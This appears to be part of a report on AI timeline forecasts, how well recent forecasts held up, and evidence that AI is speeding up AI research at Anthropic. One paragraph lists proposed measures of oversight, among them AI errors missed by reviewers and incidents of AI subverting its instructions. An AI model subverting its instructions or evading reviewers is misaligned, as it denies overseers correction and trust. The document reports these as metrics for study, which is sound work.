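Publicly reported cases are a selected sample. A company is more likely to publish an attack that it stopped than one that it missed, and a victim may prefer to say nothing. Anthropic can see only how people use Claude, and nobody else can see what an attacker does with an open-weight model on a private computer. Armies disclose successes that impress allies or frighten enemies and keep most failures secret. Counting published cases could therefore overstate or understate how often AI matters.

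It is also hard to establish who or what was responsible for an attack. Hugging Face could tell from the pattern of activity that an AI agent had attacked it, but could not tell from the log whose model it was. OpenAI then came forward as the model's owner, which a criminal or an intelligence service would not do. SC Media UK reports that during the PHP emergency, the security group Unit 42 linked an attack on a European government agency to the new flaws, but withdrew the claim two days later because it couldn't confirm how the attackers had got in.

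Even a complete and accurate account would not show what would have happened without AI. The Chinese group might have hired more hackers and broken into the same organisations. Attackers might never have learned how to exploit the PHP flaws, in which case AI created an emergency that would not otherwise have happened, or they might have learned in 2027, when no fix was being prepared. Decoy servers can help a little, because they record attacks the same way every day, whatever companies disclose. A steep rise in successful attacks on decoys would be hard to dismiss as selective reporting, although the records would not always show whether the attackers had used AI.

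## Forecasts and their record

The time between AI's first large effects and general human-level AI (AGI) limits which effects can happen before AGI. A gap of two years could allow big changes in security but much less change across the whole economy, because economic effects depend more on wide adoption. Forecasts of AGI range from next year to the middle of the century and beyond, partly because forecasters use the term for different things.

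### What each forecast dates

The AI Futures Project forecasts some of the earliest dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless AI companies deliberately slow down a lot. They define this as the point when a company would choose AI researchers alone over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Such a system could still be bad at most other work. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

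The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a panel's forecasts, made in April and May 2026, of when AI will beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predicting world events) said 2047. The assumption makes these dates earlier than they would be without it. For example, a forecaster who gives the milestone an 80% chance of coming this century, with half of that chance falling before 2050, gives it only a 40% chance of coming before 2050.

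Two founders of Google DeepMind expect AGI sooner. Hassabis expects a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities two to three years after October 2026. Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" a better than even chance before 2028, and provisionally 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Legg also co-wrote the paper by Genewein and colleagues, which places AGI at about the level of the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. The word "Minimal" suggests that his forecast uses a similar threshold.

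| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that a company would prefer to the best human AI researchers | Probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Legg | "Minimal AGI" | 65% chance before 2028 |
| Hassabis | Full range of human cognitive abilities | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
| Superforecasters on the panel | Better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
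| Experts on the panel | The same | 2050 |

The wording of a question can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports that respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, in both cases. Since machines that can do every task can do every job, most of the 69-year gap seems to come from how people react to the words "task" and "occupation". Sarma and colleagues instead say the gap exists because full automation also requires businesses to deploy the machines. They add that different ways of asking about the same event can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years.

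The AI Futures Project's forecast and the panel's are some two decades apart, and their different definitions don't explain the gap. Beating top experts is harder than beating the 90th percentile, yet Lifland and colleagues expect it much sooner. "Every occupation" is stricter than "virtually all tasks", since one profession that is hard to automate could delay the panel's milestone, but the delay would have to be very long to account for the gap. The panel also answered before the summer and autumn of 2026, which brought a lot of new evidence. As recently as August, even the AI Futures Project member who expected a Superhuman AI Researcher soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

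Most of what remains is disagreement about progress. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in an earlier round of the panel's forecasts to disagreement between experts, and about half to each expert's own uncertainty. So even if the experts agreed on a central date, the range would still be wide.

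If the period of early effects began in 2026, it will last one to three years according to Legg, Hassabis and the more confident members of the AI Futures Project, and more than 20 years according to the panel. Twenty years would be enough for today's models to change most industries, even if industries adopted them as slowly as they adopted electricity.

### How recent forecasts turned out

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace of progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected faster progress than most, but his forecasts were still too low on two difficult benchmarks.

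| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 40% at end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming) | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
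| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| GDP and employment | Most forecasters: no large effect yet | No large effect yet |

The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve an open problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions with a $1 million prize each, in about 2054. The median expert in Murphy and colleagues' study gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one or help substantially by 2040. Todd gave 7% by the end of 2027. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven problems, on the equations of fluid flow, and in November AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, as VentureBeat reported.

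Todd attributes his errors partly to expecting progress, which had sped up in 2024, to fall back somewhat towards the older trend, and partly to misjudging how benchmark scores rise. On many benchmarks, the odds of solving a problem grow by a roughly constant factor, so a rise from 2% to 4% is about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. If a model starts at 2% and its odds double every quarter, it scores 4% after three months, 25% after a year and 84% after two. Someone who saw the first two-point gain and drew a straight line would have predicted about 10% after a year.

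These misses aren't independent, because almost all of them come from the same unexpectedly fast trend. They show that forecasters underestimated progress in this period, but not that they always will. If progress slowed in 2027, people who had learned Todd's lesson would predict too much of it.

Other groups have done better or erred in the opposite direction. The AI Futures Project collected forecasts for 2025, and its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the median forecast was about right on benchmarks and too low on revenue. The forecasters also overestimated how much the public would care about AI. They were unusually interested in the subject themselves. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the 421 forecasters were recruited mainly through a newsletter and social media, and that most expected human-level AI soon. Their enthusiasm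 may have helped them in a year of fast progress.

*AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario from April 2025, predicted faster AI progress than has occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised this estimate to about 75%. At 65%, an event that the scenario placed two years after publication would come after about three. Revenue, however, exceeded the forecast. The scenario put the largest AI company's annualized revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

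How accurate a forecaster looks can also depend on when someone checks. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but their medians were later. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to the middle of 2028. An AI company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Moving a median by more than a year after three months' evidence is reasonable, but it suggests that the next three months could move it by a similar amount.

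Anthropic also gave an early date, predicting very powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restates the prediction in testable terms and gives it about a 6% chance of coming true.

### Capabilities and effects

On this record, forecasters erred more about AI's capabilities than about its economic effects. They greatly underestimated progress in mathematics and programming, somewhat underestimated AI revenue, and correctly predicted that GDP and employment would barely change. They could be wrong about revenue and still right about GDP because even $100 billion is only about 0.3% of US GDP, and much of that revenue comes from customers abroad.

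Being right about GDP took little skill, though. Someone who predicted "no large effect" every year without looking at AI would have been right every time so far. The forecasters' success is therefore weak evidence about whether they would notice a change coming.

Well-known predictions about jobs have mostly been too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by September. One, a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, came true on time. The four misses included radiologists becoming obsolete and AI agents joining the workforce in 2025. Five is a small sample, and the site picks the "loudest" predictions, which tend to be extreme. It also grades a prediction that comes true a year late the same as one that never comes true. Another of the misses was the claim that AI would write 90% of code by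 2025. Anthropic passed that figure for its own code by September 2026, although it is not a typical company. Todd allows for such delays with a rule of thumb that what company leaders predict in six months will happen in six to 18.

Hardly any forecasts of AI's effect on security have been scored. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked the panel about losses from cybercrime and about harmful AI incidents, but these forecasts are too recent to have much of a record. It will also be hard to tell whether AI caused any rise in cybercrime losses, even if forecasts of the total can be scored.

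### AI that speeds up AI research

The period before AGI could be much shorter than past trends imply if AI takes over part of AI research. Genewein and colleagues divide recent progress into three factors. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computation, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on hardware, and new algorithms need only about a third as much computation as the previous year's for the same result. Together, these factors multiply AI's effective computing power by about eleven a year, which Genewein and colleagues round down to ten. AI that is good at research could improve the algorithms faster, which would produce AI that is better at research.

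This loop keeps accelerating only if AI's research ability grows faster than the remaining improvements get harder to find. Suppose the first doubling of that ability takes 12 months. If each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 24 months (12 + 6 + 3 and so on). If each takes 90% as long, they fit into ten years. If each takes longer than the last, progress slows down. Nothing real can double forever, and Genewein and colleagues expect shortages and other frictions to turn the growth into an S-curve, but they don't know at what point.

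METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before is the best evidence that the loop has started. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains that the figure comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as in the preceding year and a half (95% interval, 1.5 to 2.8). METR says it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3. Lorica reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, so seeing it might not settle the matter.

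METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, which would mean that AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). In August, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4%. Lifland and colleagues then extrapolated in several ways and got dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher from February 2027 to mid-2028. Most of these methods rely on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's own figures, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. If the true acceleration is 1.3 times and AI's share is still 80%, AI speeds up progress by only about a quarter.

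### How much faster the researchers would have to be

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much faster researchers must improve algorithms for overall AI progress to double in speed. Progress comes from more training compute and better algorithms, and researchers speed up only the algorithms. If compute contributes C to yearly progress and algorithms contribute S, doubling the total while C stays the same requires algorithms to contribute 2S + C, which is 2 + C/S times their original contribution. That is 3 times if the two contributions were originally equal, and 2.5 times if algorithms contributed twice as much as compute. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to 2 to 3 because METR's figures are uncertain.

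Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally and that algorithmic progress rises with the square root of each. Without extra experiments, doubling or tripling the pace of progress therefore takes four to nine times as much research labour. Because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, she estimates that labour would have to speed up perhaps tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold.

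The match between 10 and 12 is weak support. Developers in METR's first trial badly misjudged their own speed. In May, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

Cotra's square-root assumption is important. If labour and experiments instead substitute for each other as poorly as tasks do in economic models with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5, algorithmic progress could not double, however fast the researchers worked, because experiments would limit it. In that case, either METR's estimate is too high or AI is also helping researchers learn more from each experiment. The second is plausible, because researchers can save a lot of computing power by using AI to predict which ideas will fail.

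### Measuring the automation of research

Anthropic reported in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. That estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

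The difference between the two figures shows why code is a poor measure of research, since someone still has to choose what to build and judge the results. The 26% also provides a rough check on Cotra's estimate. If AI did 26% of the work for free and everyone moved to the rest, the weak-link formula with σ at 0.5 gives 1 / 0.74², or about 1.8 times the output. For output to reach ten times its original level, AI would also have to make people more than five times as fast at the other 74%. That may be possible, but it is a much larger speedup than any trial has found.

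*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing benchmarks mostly test software engineering and miss work such as deciding which ideas to pursue. It proposes 14 measures, including randomised comparisons of people with and without AI, how researchers spend their time, the number of researchers, how a company divides its computing power, and the share of research spending that goes to capital rather than staff. No measure is sufficient alone, because each can change for reasons other than automation. The number of researchers might fall because a company ran short of money, for example, but automation would be the more likely explanation if computing power per researcher rose at the same time and results kept coming.

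Other measures concern control. They include how often companies use AI for high-stakes decisions, how many AI errors human reviewers miss, and incidents in which AI subverts its instructions. Chan and colleagues think faster research could widen the gap between how much oversight is needed and how much people manage. Faster research could also produce better tools for checking AI's work.

Companies have reasons to keep such data private. Sarma and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance on triggers that would force planners to revise assumptions that AGI is far away, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks by itself, or the substantial automation of more than half of AI research. METR estimates that the best models can already complete week-long tasks about half the time. Anthropic's 26%, if it measures something similar, is about half the level needed for the second trigger,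 after only six months of rapid growth.

Anthropic's own safety policy has a threshold that is met if capabilities progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is the plausible cause. The company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. By METR's figures, that depends on whether the threshold counts the whole acceleration or only the 1.7-fold part due to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

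### What could hold it back

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI without people, less than a year away. He adds that the estimates may be wrong or bottlenecks may yet appear.

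The weak-link models give a reason to take that caveat seriously. A bottleneck is hard to notice when the other steps are also slow. When people needed a month to write the code for an experiment, a week's wait for computing power hardly mattered, but once AI writes the code in an hour, that wait takes up nearly all of the total time. The most likely limits are computing power for experiments, the length of large training runs, and the staff who decide which results to trust. Growth in chips and electricity depends on factories and power stations, which AI can't yet speed up much.

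Faster AI research also doesn't speed up every ability equally. Models may improve quickly at tasks a computer can score but still lack records of how a particular hospital or grants office works. A Superhuman AI Researcher might find ways to learn from far less data, and AGI would then follow soon afterwards. If it couldn't, AI would become much stronger but its abilities would remain uneven. Even that would be difficult for governments because, as Chan and colleagues point out, faster research doesn't reduce the time institutions need to understand a technology.

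### Why a particular ability is hard to date

A trend in average performance isn't enough to predict when AI will gain a particular ability. An average across ten abilities can rise from 50% to 60% because each improves by ten points, or because one goes from 0% to 100%. If that one ability is breaking into hardened networks, the second case would affect security far more than the first.

Many effects also begin at a threshold that nobody knows beforehand. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, stopped relying only on METR's time horizon to predict when the Automated Coder will arrive, because it was unclear which horizon would be long enough, or whether any would. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers, using the doubling time of the speed-up minus one. If AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast today and the extra 0.5 doubles every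 six months, they will be five times as fast in 18 months and 20 times as fast in about 31. Even if that trend held exactly, not knowing whether full automation corresponds to a speed-up of five or 20 would leave the date uncertain by about a year.

Steady improvement at each step of a task can look like a sudden leap in the result. AISI's range The Last Ones takes 32 steps. If the steps are independent and the agent gets one try at each, its chance of finishing changes like this:

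| Success rate at each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |
| 99.9% | 97% |

Someone watching only for completed attacks would see almost nothing until the agent was very good at every step. Partial scores give earlier warning, so testers have a reason to record how far each failed attempt got. But these scores can't show whether the last step contains a new kind of obstacle.

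Forecast errors also grow quickly when the quantity being forecast grows exponentially. Genewein and colleagues' figure of tenfold yearly growth in effective compute could be too high or too low. Over four years, fivefold yearly growth would multiply effective compute by 625, while twentyfold yearly growth would multiply it by 160,000. A median between them is of little use to a planner who has to be ready for both.

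Forecasts can also change what they predict. If experts warn that AI will soon help criminals exploit a widely used program, and its largest users fix it first, the attacks may never come. A simple scorecard would count that useful warning as a miss. Predictions of imminent AGI may instead make it arrive sooner, by attracting money for chips and researchers. Lifland and colleagues' 2027 forecast assumes no substantial slowdown, but they published it partly to argue for one. If governments agreed to a pause, the forecast could no longer be tested.

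Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts, which give the probability of an outcome under each of several decisions. For a newly discovered software flaw, a forecaster might estimate the chance of mass attacks if most servers get the fix within a day, and the chance if half never get it. At most one of these situations will occur, so nobody can score both estimates, but a government deciding whether to pay for repairs needs to know the difference between them.
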